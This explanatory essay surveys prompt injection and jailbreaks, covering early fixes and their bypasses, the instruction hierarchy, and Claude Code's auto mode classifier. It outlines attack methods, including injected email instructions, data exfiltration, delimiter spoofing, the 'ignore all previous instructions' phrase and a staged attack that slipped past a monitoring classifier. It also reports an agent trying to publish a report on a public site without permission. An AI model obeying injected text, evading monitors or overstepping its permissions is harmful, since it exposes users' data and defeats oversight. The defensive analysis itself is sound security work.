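# Why practitioners underestimate how hard it is to secure language model systems

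## What are prompt injection and jailbreaks, and what would count as fixing them?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two common attacks on products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a prompt injection, a model reads text from an untrusted source and treats it as instructions, against the wishes of the user or the developer. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Since then, practitioners (the engineers, vendors, security staff, commentators and officials who build, sell, deploy or publicly judge these products) have repeatedly expected a fix, and outsiders have repeatedly broken the fixes that came. Whether those expectations were mistaken depends a good deal on what counts as a fix, and people use the word for at least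 four different things.

### One stream of text

A language model on its own only continues text. People use language model systems, which combine a model with the instructions, data, tools and checks that surround it in a product.

Suppose Dana has an assistant that handles her email. The developer has given it standing instructions in ordinary English, such as to keep summaries short and never to send anything without asking. Each morning, when Dana asks what came in overnight, the software around the model fetches a dozen new messages from colleagues, a bank and a garden centre. It joins the instructions, her question and the messages into one long document, cuts that document into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes the sequence to the model. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats this until the answer is complete. If the answer contains a request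 to use a tool, for instance to send an email, ordinary software carries out the request. A system that can take actions like this is called an agent.

Now suppose the garden centre's newsletter includes a sentence instructing any software that reads it to put the newsletter at the top of the summary, marked urgent. Neither Dana nor the developer asked for that. But the sentence reaches the model in the same sequence as their words and is a clear English instruction, so the model will sometimes act on it.

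A conventional mail program can safely display a message full of commands, because the code that displays mail never runs what it displays. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such division between data and instructions inside it: "there is only ever 'next token'". The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security flaws in language model products to the same cause, that data and instructions share a channel, and likens it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

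Developers do label the parts of a model's input. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, every message has a role that determines how much authority its instructions carry. OpenAI's own rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool output, such as a fetched newsletter, has no authority unless a higher-ranking source grants it some, so the model is supposed to ignore the garden centre's instructions.

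But the label is itself part of the model's input. In OpenAI's published format for its gpt-oss models, the roles appear as marker tokens within the sequence that the model reads. Training makes a model likely to give those markers the right weight, but no separate mechanism forces it to. OpenAI acknowledges in the same *Model Spec* that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

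Deciding where the boundary should be is also harder than it looks. OpenAI's "user" role is also a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply, so the label doesn't always show who wrote the text. If Dana pastes the newsletter into her own message, the garden centre's sentence arrives under her name. She might also tell the assistant to do whatever Tom's email asks, and then she wants it to follow instructions in an incoming email. A rule that the assistant must never follow such instructions would be simple, but it would break her request.

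### Who attacks whom

The newsletter is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker is a third party who doesn't need access to Dana's assistant, because anyone can send her email. As NIST points out, the person harmed is usually the user, in this case Dana. A misplaced newsletter is only a nuisance, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a more serious case of the same attack. A user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and one message misleads the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI compares this to phishing, with the model deceived instead of a person.

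In a direct prompt injection, Dana is the attacker and the developer is the target. She types something meant to override the standing instructions, perhaps to make the assistant reveal them because a competitor wants to see how the product works.

In a jailbreak, Dana is also working against the developer, but she is trying to get past a refusal. Suppose the developer has configured the assistant to decline to write abusive messages. Dana is furious with her landlord and keeps reframing her request until the assistant writes one. Her jailbreak is narrow if it unblocks only this message, and universal if the same technique unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, such as writing abusive messages in general.

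In practice, people use these terms inconsistently. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", and Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, a feature for Microsoft, uses "jailbreak" for direct attacks in general. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), a report on an industry ranking of risks, is broad enough to include a legitimate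 user's input that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer never intended. So a vendor that announces progress against "prompt injection" may have measured any of several things.

The two problems also need different fixes. Perfectly separating Dana's words from the garden centre's would end indirect prompt injection. It would not help with the letter to the landlord, because that request comes from Dana, who is entitled to make requests, and the failure is in what the model agrees to do for her.

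### Four things people call a fix

When a vendor says that it has fixed an attack on Dana's assistant, it may mean any of the following.

1. Blocking one reported example: the newsletter that somebody complained about no longer works.
2. Blocking a technique: a whole way of carrying out the attack no longer works, whatever the wording.
3. Lowering the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a given test that achieve their goal.
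4. Removing the vulnerability class, meaning the whole family of flaws with a common cause: no incoming email can act as an instruction unless Dana wants it to.

The vendor can quickly block the reported example by adding a guardrail, a separate check that screens the model's inputs or outputs. The guardrail catches the garden centre's sentence, but a week later a shoe shop words the same request differently and goes to the top of the summary. David C warns against such filters because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

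Real repairs are often a little broader than that and still leave the model unchanged. In January 2026 Willison, who keeps a public record of these attacks, described one on Superhuman's email assistant. An untrusted email had made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix. The root cause was a rule that let the program load images from a particular Google address. Closing that route matters a great deal to Superhuman's customers, but it would not make the model any better at telling a stranger's email from a request by its user.

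To block a technique, the vendor has to find a feature that many attacks share. Suppose the garden centre hid its sentence in white text on a white background so that Dana wouldn't notice it. The vendor can strip out all invisible text before the model reads anything, which works for any wording in any language. The garden centre then puts the sentence in the footer in ordinary black type. If other senders do the same, the share of attempts that succeed next month may be no lower than before, even though the vendor has permanently blocked hidden text.

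Anthropic had restricted the tool Claude uses to open web pages, to stop attackers from extracting private data by having Claude visit an address with the data written into it. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found an exception in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception, as Willison reported in July 2026. Both the rule and the repair are deterministic, because they work every time on what they cover. Microsoft (2025) likewise sorts its own defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones. The deterministic ones include blocking "known data exfiltration methods", so that guarantee covers only the ways of smuggling data out that are already known.

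A lower success rate is a different sort of achievement, because it can cover attacks that nobody has listed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor trains the model on thousands of examples and cuts the share of planted instructions that work from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. Dana is much safer, but this class of attack still sometimes works. A sender who writes to a hundred users like her should expect about one success, and one who tries Dana a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, if the tries are independent.

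Even a measured success rate of zero doesn't rule out a successful attack. Fernando Irarrázaval ran a public challenge in which people tried to make his AI assistant leak a secret by sending it email. About 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison wrote in June 2026 that the result matched his impression that AI companies' training has made these attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. If each attempt had a one in 2,000 chance of working, all 6,000 would still fail about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that future attackers resemble the people who entered the challenge, but somebody who designs an attack around the particular defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack, may be very different.

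Removing the class of attack would mean that Dana's vendor no longer had to care how clever the sender was. Database programmers have such a remedy for SQL injection. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have one, though this is a judgement about current technology, not a proof. In July 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot for Word that let hidden instructions in one document copy themselves into the next. Microsoft had had 144 days to work on it, and no mitigation yet covered the full class of attack.

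Containment, which is separate from all four, means limiting what a system can do so that a successful attack causes little harm. If Dana's assistant can read mail but cannot send anything or open web pages, the garden centre may still appear at the top of the summary, but nobody will get her bank statements that way. In June 2026 OpenAI began to offer many ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode built on this idea. It restricts the outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says it does not keep injected instructions out of the content ChatGPT reads, so they can still distort an answer. The setting makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful, and OpenAI's security chief recommended it for people at elevated risk, not for everyone.

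Much official and professional advice now leans this way. The non-profit project OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its industry risk ranking with a statement by its founder, Steve Wilson, that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can reach and do. David C goes further, saying that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

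Vendors usually combine several of these measures, so one announcement can describe different kinds of fix. OpenAI, which calls prompt injection a "hard, open problem", trains its models to ignore injected instructions, which lowers the attacks' success rate. It also runs monitors that block examples and techniques, and it can update them quickly when a new attack appears. For containment, it confines the programs that its models run and asks users to confirm purchases. OpenAI did not present any of these measures as eliminating the whole class of attacks.

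The four meanings also apply to jailbreaks, with small changes. A developer can block the exact wording that got Dana her abusive letter, block the general trick behind it, or make such tricks succeed less often, but after any of these a user may still be able to talk the model out of a refusal. Containment helps less with jailbreaks. When the user wants forbidden information, the answer itself does the harm, and a model without tools can still give it.

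### What counts as underestimating the problem

Practitioners underestimate the problem when they expect a stronger kind of fix than they get, or expect the right kind too soon. If Dana's vendor promises to block the garden centre's newsletter by Friday and does so, it hasn't underestimated the problem, even if one from the shoe shop gets through on Monday. If the vendor promises that the next model will stop such tricks, and that model only makes them ten times rarer, it has underestimated the problem, even though its customers are better off. A vendor that forecasts a tenfold drop within a year and gets it after three has also underestimated the problem, because it expected the right kind of fix too soon.

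People can also overestimate how hard these systems are to secure. If Willison's impression is correct, anyone who said in 2023 that training would never make these attacks noticeably harder was too pessimistic. A company that releases an agent while openly stating that prompt injection remains unsolved has chosen to accept a risk. That choice may be reckless or sensible, but the company has not misjudged how hard the problem is.

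Vague claims are hard to judge. A vendor that says its product "stops" prompt injection could mean only that it stops most attacks in the vendor's own tests, but a customer is likely to expect it to stop all of them. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how they reduce it. A forecast with no date is even harder to judge, because it can go unfulfilled for years without being wrong.

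## Which early fixes for prompt injection were expected to work, and what became of them?

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output something silly instead, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. On 12 September Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, though he later acknowledged that a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the same term in May. People proposed fixes almost at once, and others broke most of them within days.

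### Warnings, quotation marks and detectors

The simplest fix was to warn the model. Goodside had already tried telling GPT-3 that the passage it was given might contain trick directions and that it must not follow them, but GPT-3 still followed them.

Goodside then suggested putting the passage inside quotation marks, in a format that programs use to exchange data. The idea came from ordinary software, where a database that receives a customer's name in quotation marks treats everything between them as a name, even if the customer has typed a command. Willison passed the suggestion on as a promising workaround, then added that Brian Mastenbrook had found a passage that seemed to get past it. Database software follows fixed rules about what quotation marks mean, but GPT-3 had no such rules and processed them as more text. Four days later, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison,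 2022) quoted a comment in which the engineer known as Glyph made much the same point, that the older defences correct errors of syntax and a prompt in English has no formal syntax to correct.

Others proposed adding a second model call. The first call would perform a task such as translation, and the second would check the input for an attack or the output for signs that one had succeeded. But the checker also has to process the attacker's text. Marco Buono wrote an injection that targeted both the translator and the checker, and the checker reported that nothing was wrong.

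In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, a post of 17 September in the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), Willison conceded that these ideas sounded promising and that it was easy to think of a case where they worked. But he objected that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is no good against people looking for the other 1 per cent. False alarms would also be a nuisance, because a translation service with such a filter couldn't translate a blog post about prompt injection.

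That standard is demanding because it requires removing the whole vulnerability class. Somebody who only wants fewer successful attacks can reasonably settle for less, and Willison allowed that a 95 per cent defence might be good enough for some applications. In *Three years later*, a post for the security vendor Superagent, Zabihi wrote that Willison had been "mostly right at the time" but that builders could now use AI to "meaningfully defend" their agents. Superagent had an interest in that conclusion, and a joint test published the next month got past all twelve of the defences it covered, including detectors. Still, a detector can meaningfully reduce successful attacks even if it cannot stop a determined attacker, so the two positions are closer than the posts' titles suggest.

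On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and strangers soon used prompt injection to make it threaten the president. They didn't need to know how to program, because they could copy an attack that had worked for somebody else and change a few words.

The early proposals came from individuals thinking aloud on Twitter, so their failure is weak evidence of what the industry expected. Willison rejected nearly all of them, but he was hopeful about one remedy, which was to give GPT-3 separate inputs for instructions and data, much as programmers use parameterized queries to prevent SQL injection. He had "no idea how feasible this is", and Niel Thiart pointed out that one of OpenAI's editing models already took two inputs and was still open to injection through the second. On 16 September Willison still hoped that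 vendors could provide a clean separation, though he wanted formal research to prove that it worked. The next day he suspected that it was very hard, since the vendors knew about the problem and would otherwise have fixed it.

### ChatML and the word "solve"

Less than six months later, OpenAI released a format roughly like this, called ChatML (Chat Markup Language). It came out on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside developers. In *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, Rickard (2023) found the format more interesting than the price, which was a tenth of what OpenAI charged for its previous leading model.

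Earlier GPT models took a single run of unstructured text. ChatML divided the text into messages, each with a header that identified its source as the system (for the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. OpenAI wrote in the documentation that because the model could now tell the developer's instructions from the user's, this format "gives an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections".

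An attacker can get round headers like these in two ways, and ChatML dealt properly with only one, which is to forge a header so that a user's message appears to come from the developer. OpenAI warned that this was possible if developers sent everything as one raw string, and compared it to SQL injection. The structured version of the format prevents this forgery, because the software inserts the headers and treats anything a user types as part of the user's message.

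An attacker's other option is to leave the headers alone and write something that the model follows anyway. Whether this works depends on how much weight the model has learned in training to give to the source of an instruction. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that it had trained its models on only a few system messages so far, and that they paid much more attention to examples in the user's messages. It expected to change that "in the near future". Meanwhile, if an instruction didn't work in the system message, developers could try putting it in a user message, which meant putting the trusted instruction back in the same place as the untrusted text.

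OpenAI was cautious about when ChatML would solve prompt injection, calling it an opportunity to do so "eventually" and giving no date. But it wrote as if the model could already tell the developer from the user, when ChatML's headers only made it possible to train a model to do so. Labworks' *ChatML*, a post by a developer who builds on these models, reported that the separation "doesn't actually work today" because users could still get the assistant to reveal the developer's instructions. Despite this failed test, the developer expected the problem to go away eventually, having taken the opportunity OpenAI described as a plan to "mitigate or even eliminate" prompt injection.

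But on 13 April 2023, six weeks after the release, Willison added a note to his first post saying that the separation he had hoped for now looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

The idea that roles add some security survived, but this is a much weaker claim than that they "solve" prompt injection. Include Security (2024), a consultancy, told developers in January 2024 that using roles was "inherently more secure" than joining everything into one prompt, because it gave the model a chance to tell the parts apart. It expected some readers to object that the parts all get joined together in the end, and agreed that they do. Its advice is reasonable as a claim about relative risk.

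OpenAI later removed the ChatML file from its public code repository. When a developer, hanchung.lee, asked on the company's forum when it would return, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that there were no current plans to republish it. Nobody in the exchange mentioned prompt injection, so the removal is not evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind about it. OpenAI's most hopeful sentence about prompt injection is now found mainly in other people's copies. One is *openai's chat markup language*, which edwardzjl (2023) saved in December 2023 with a notice at the top that the page was no longer maintained.

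### Delimiters

That spring, Isa Fulford of OpenAI and Andrew Ng presented a video course, *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, made "in partnership with OpenAI". On a slide titled "Avoiding Prompt Injections", they advised developers to put delimiters, such as a row of special punctuation marks, before and after any untrusted text. They called this "a helpful technique to try and avoid prompt injections" and explained that, because of the delimiters, "the model kind of knows" which text to summarise.

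Eight months after Goodside's quotation marks, a course slide with OpenAI's logo on it recommended essentially the same fix, which was to put delimiters around untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, tested it on 11 May. He first ran the course's own example, which asked for a summary of a passage containing a planted request for a poem. The model summarised the request and wrote no poem, as the course had said it would. He then tried a passage that included the delimiters themselves, and the model wrote a poem. A developer could prevent that by stripping the delimiters out of the untrusted text, or by using random ones that an attacker can't guess, so Willison also tried a passage with no delimiters in it. The model wrote a poem again.

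The second success is more important. Stripping or randomising the delimiters stops an attacker from faking the end of the quoted section, just as ChatML's structured form stops a forged header, but it cannot stop the model from following instructions inside that section. A developer who tried only the example on the slide would have seen the defence work.

The presenters hedged with "try and avoid", and their phrase "kind of knows" fairly describes how a model treats a delimiter. But they gave beginners no sign that the technique was easy to beat, and they presented it under a title that covered the whole problem. Willison praised the rest of the course but called that part "very misleading". He also wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first time OpenAI had published its own solution to prompt injection. The ChatML documentation, published two months earlier, had only described a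 possible future solution, while the course gave developers a technique to use.

In July 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that OpenAI's guidance on writing prompts still recommended wrapping untrusted data in delimiters. He couldn't tell whether the company was training its models to respect them.

### The instruction hierarchy

ChatML and the delimiters both labelled the text but left the model to interpret the labels. The next step was to train the model to obey them. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, published in April 2024 by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, argued that prompt injections, jailbreaks and similar attacks all worked because models gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. The paper compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. It proposed that models give priority to the developer's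 system message first, then the user, then anything that comes back from a tool, which is a simpler form of the ranking now in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

A model can't ignore every low-ranking instruction, because most of what users ask for is legitimate. So the team made two kinds of training example. For harmless requests, they took a compound instruction, such as one for a poem of a certain length in Spanish, broke it into pieces and put the pieces at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole instruction had come from the highest rank. For conflicting requests, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't carry on. Another model, rewarded for confusing the first, wrote injections for the web-search examples.

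As a shortcut, the team treated every instruction in web pages and tools as one to ignore. That protects Dana from instructions in the garden centre's newsletter, but it would also stop her assistant from doing what Tom's email asks when she has told it to. The team listed this as something to refine.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way and compared it with a version that had the same general training but no hierarchy examples. The model trained on the hierarchy did better on every main test of attacks. The largest gain, 63 per cent, was in resisting attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model had learnt something more general than a list of known tricks. However, on two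 tests of innocent requests that look suspicious, it refused or ignored too many.

Wallace and colleagues were confident that more data would bring large further gains. But they ended by writing that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks", and they left open whether language models could ever be robust enough for agents in high-stakes work. Their analogies suggested stronger protection than that. They noted that programmers had solved SQL injection by not treating user input as privileged instructions, and presented the instruction hierarchy as the counterpart for language models. Database software enforces that separation every time, but training only makes a model more likely to follow the hierarchy, so the method could lower the attack success rate but not guarantee that attacks would fail.

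Three months later, on 18 July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that used the method. In The Verge's *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole*, Olivier Godement, who led OpenAI's product for developers, said the technique "basically teaches the model to really follow and comply with the developer system message". Typing "ignore all previous instructions" at suspected bots on social media and then asking for a poem was by then a popular joke. The reporter asked whether the technique should therefore stop this attack, and Godement replied, "That's exactly it."

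TechRadar's headline, *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore*, was even firmer. The article itself was inconsistent, saying that users could no longer erase the developer's instructions "so easily" but also that the model would reject any prompt that tried to misalign its behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool*, which covered the research paper, stayed close to the researchers' findings.

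A bypass of GPT-4o mini's instruction hierarchy appeared within a day. Someone who posts as Pliny the Prompter published an input that made the model abandon a developer's instruction to translate into French. Willison (2024) commented in *Prompt injection sample against gpt-4o-mini*, "Clearly not quite there yet!" Over the following weekend Rehberger ran a fuller test, described in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*. He set up an assistant whose system message contained a secret code and an order to keep it secret, and got it to take on a new identity, reveal the code and print its whole system message. He concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" and that developers should not rely on them alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

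Rehberger also found a problem that better training on the same ranks would not fix. Developers often paste untrusted data into the system message or the user's message, which gives the data that message's rank. As far as he could tell, the hierarchy did not address this.

But Rehberger did see improvements. An injection's effects faded sooner as the conversation went on, although repeating the attack brought them back. He also passed on a result from Edoardo Debenedetti, who had run the model on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents. Attackers reached their goal 20 per cent less often than with the larger GPT-4o. Willison (2024), a sceptic, linked to the post in a note of the same title and summed it up as showing "little impact at all on common prompt injection approaches". That is harsher than what Rehberger wrote and hard to reconcile with the AgentDojo figure.

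Taken literally, Godement said that the training should stop one famous trick. Neither Pliny nor Rehberger used that trick, so they didn't prove him wrong. But the trick had come to stand for prompt injection in general, and the reporter went on to discuss agents that might send a user's whole inbox to a stranger. In that context, an unqualified yes was bound to sound like a claim about the whole problem, and OpenAI's own researchers had written three months earlier that such a claim would be false. The Verge then turned "should stop" into "will block". OpenAI's launch announcement was more careful than Godement's spoken answer. Rehberger noticed that it presented the hierarchy as a matter of safety and never used the word "security".

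OpenAI was still working on the method two years after the paper. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (March 2026) introduced a new set of training tasks, simple enough for a short program to grade, and reported their effect on an internal version of GPT-5 Mini. One test used attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break into one another's prompts. The model's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, when a user attacked a developer's instructions. It stayed at 0.86 when the system message conflicted with the developer's. The paper's table headed "No capability regressions" also shows that a measure of how much people preferred the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

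These are good results for the third kind of fix, though OpenAI ran the tests itself. It described one of the two test sets covering injections through tools as static, meaning that the attacks were fixed in advance and not designed against this model. In June 2026, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still found no published method that handled more than three or four ranks, or that taught a model to treat a serious violation as worse than a trivial one.

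### OpenAI's expectations from 2025

By the time OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, it no longer wrote about eventually solving prompt injection. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed the browser's protections in a Twitter post, then called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" on which attackers would spend significant time and resources. Willison was glad to see the admission. Stuckey wanted people to be able to trust the agent as they would a very competent and security-conscious colleague. That is a high standard, but it allows for some failures, since even competent colleagues occasionally fall for phishing emails.

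In November OpenAI published an explanation of prompt injection for the general public and called it "a frontier security challenge". The following month, according to Tech Digest, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the same post OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find new attacks before outsiders did. The attacker tried an injection in simulation, used the agent's response to adjust the attack, and tried again. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that deterministic guarantees would be "challenging".

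News coverage focused on OpenAI's admission. The headline of a Fortune report, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), continued "may never be fully 'solved'" and added that experts regarded the risk as "a feature not a bug". The press was roughly right this time, though readers could easily miss that OpenAI also expected to keep making attacks rarer and harder.

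In 2023, OpenAI told developers that its new data format offered a chance to "eventually solve" prompt injections. In 2025, it said publicly that a full solution would probably never come. The later statement is the clearest sign that the earlier expectation was wrong, at least if "solve" meant removing the whole class of attacks. No failed test could have refuted the 2023 statement, because it gave no date. The reversal may be smaller than these statements suggest, since the first came from a preview document about the format and may have reflected one engineer's optimism more than a company forecast. The 2024 paper was also already cautious.

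In March 2026 OpenAI published a post on designing agents to resist prompt injection, which included an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported in 2025. The attack text looks like a routine office email, with a list of tasks about job descriptions and budgets, and it claims that the assistant has full authorization for what follows. It has little in common with the blunt commands of 2022, so a filter built to catch those would miss it. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped treating injection as a matter of filtering inputs and had begun to treat it like social engineering aimed at employees. Companies that train staff to spot fraud usually expect that some employees will still be fooled, so they also require a second signature on large payments.

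Lockdown Mode, which followed in June 2026, is a precaution of that sort. OpenAI accurately described it as a way to limit the damage from an injection rather than prevent one. But the setting is optional, and most users still depend mainly on the model's training and the monitors around it.

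## How have recent claims about the security of AI agents held up?

Two months after OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode as an option, Anthropic made a different kind of safeguard the default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code can change files, run commands and use the network on the user's own computer, so an attacker who takes control of it can do a lot of damage. The safeguard, called auto mode, uses a classifier to review the agent's actions instead of a human approving them. Anthropic's staff made strong claims for it in July and August 2026, and on 26 August an outside researcher published an attack that got past it more than half the time.

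### What auto mode does

Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that people eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Users could avoid the questions by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, but sandboxes took effort to set up and maintain. They could also turn the questions off and let Claude act freely, which Anthropic called unsafe in most situations. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as "a middle path" that carried less risk than skipping permissions altogether.

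Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes how the later version works. When Claude proposes an action, the classifier checks whether it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and whether it fits what the user asked for. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside address. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking permission. Separate detectors scan the web pages, files and tool results that Claude reads, and add a warning when something looks like an injection.

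In one example Anthropic gave from its own offices, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do next. Claude had picked a terrible workaround without anyone attacking it. Auto mode is meant to catch both mistakes like this and deliberate attacks, but a good record on mistakes is weak evidence of how well it will stop an attacker who has studied it.

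### What Anthropic claimed

In May 2026 Anthropic's engineers made modest claims about auto mode. *How we contain Claude across products* reported that auto mode missed about 17 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. The engineers described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", and wrote that "protection in the model layer will never be 100% effective".

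Two months later, at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Willison asked two people who work on Claude Code how Anthropic ran it safely, given the threat of prompt injection. They answered that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes one of them, the product lead Cat Wu, as adding, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". His transcript then omits some words and continues with a milder claim, that risks in the main categories, such as prompt injection and data theft, were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Wu promised that Anthropic would publish evaluations within weeks. Later in July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote, in a remark that Willison reposted, that the company's new model, Claude Opus 5, was "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

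For evaluations published on 7 August, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, with 72 indirect prompt injections that Anthropic hadn't seen. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer, let through 42 of 720 attacks (5.83 per cent).

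Thariq Shihipar, the other Anthropic employee at the conference, wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent's dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

Anthropic published several limitations with the results. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advised readers to treat the figures as measuring the underlying model, not all the safeguards in a product. It added that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

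That advice is more important than it sounds, because Anthropic also reports that attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average when every permission check was bypassed. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop in this test. The zero is good evidence that Anthropic has trained its models to resist injections of this sort, but weak evidence about what auto mode does once a model has been fooled.

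A separate test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is more informative about the classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and counted how many the classifier missed. Anthropic used some of those attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

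Anthropic warned that Apollo had built these attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and that 7 per cent was not the miss rate to expect in ordinary use. Even so, a classifier that missed 7 per cent of these attacks did not mitigate "every attack". Anthropic ended the announcement by saying that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

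The day after the announcement, Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect a user against a malicious software package whose installation looked like a routine part of the job.

### Rehberger's attack

Johann Rehberger paraphrased a post by Cherny as saying that layered defences could reduce injections by unseen attacks to approximately zero. Rehberger, who had bypassed OpenAI's instruction hierarchy two years earlier, wanted to see how that claim held up against an attack aimed specifically at Claude Code's defences. Writing as wunderwuzzi in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported on 26 August that a request to summarise a web page could end with Claude Code running an attacker's program on the user's machine.

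Rehberger tried three variants of his attack, five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that two variants worked three times and the third worked four times, so ten of the fifteen runs succeeded. Rehberger's program opened the calculator, which The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026) describes as a harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. In one variant, the attack started a second Claude session with its own access to tools.

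Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the variants are pooled, the results are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. Rehberger called them "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". But the exact rate doesn't matter much, because an attacker who can set a trap for many users would be content with far less than 40 per cent.

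The attack worked because each of Claude's actions looked reasonable on its own. Claude correctly refused to run a suspicious program, but Rehberger had counted on that refusal, and the alternative Claude chose did the damage. Crosley explains that an earlier step had changed the agent's environment so that a harmless-looking command had a harmful effect. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to remember the earlier step and work out how it affected the later one.

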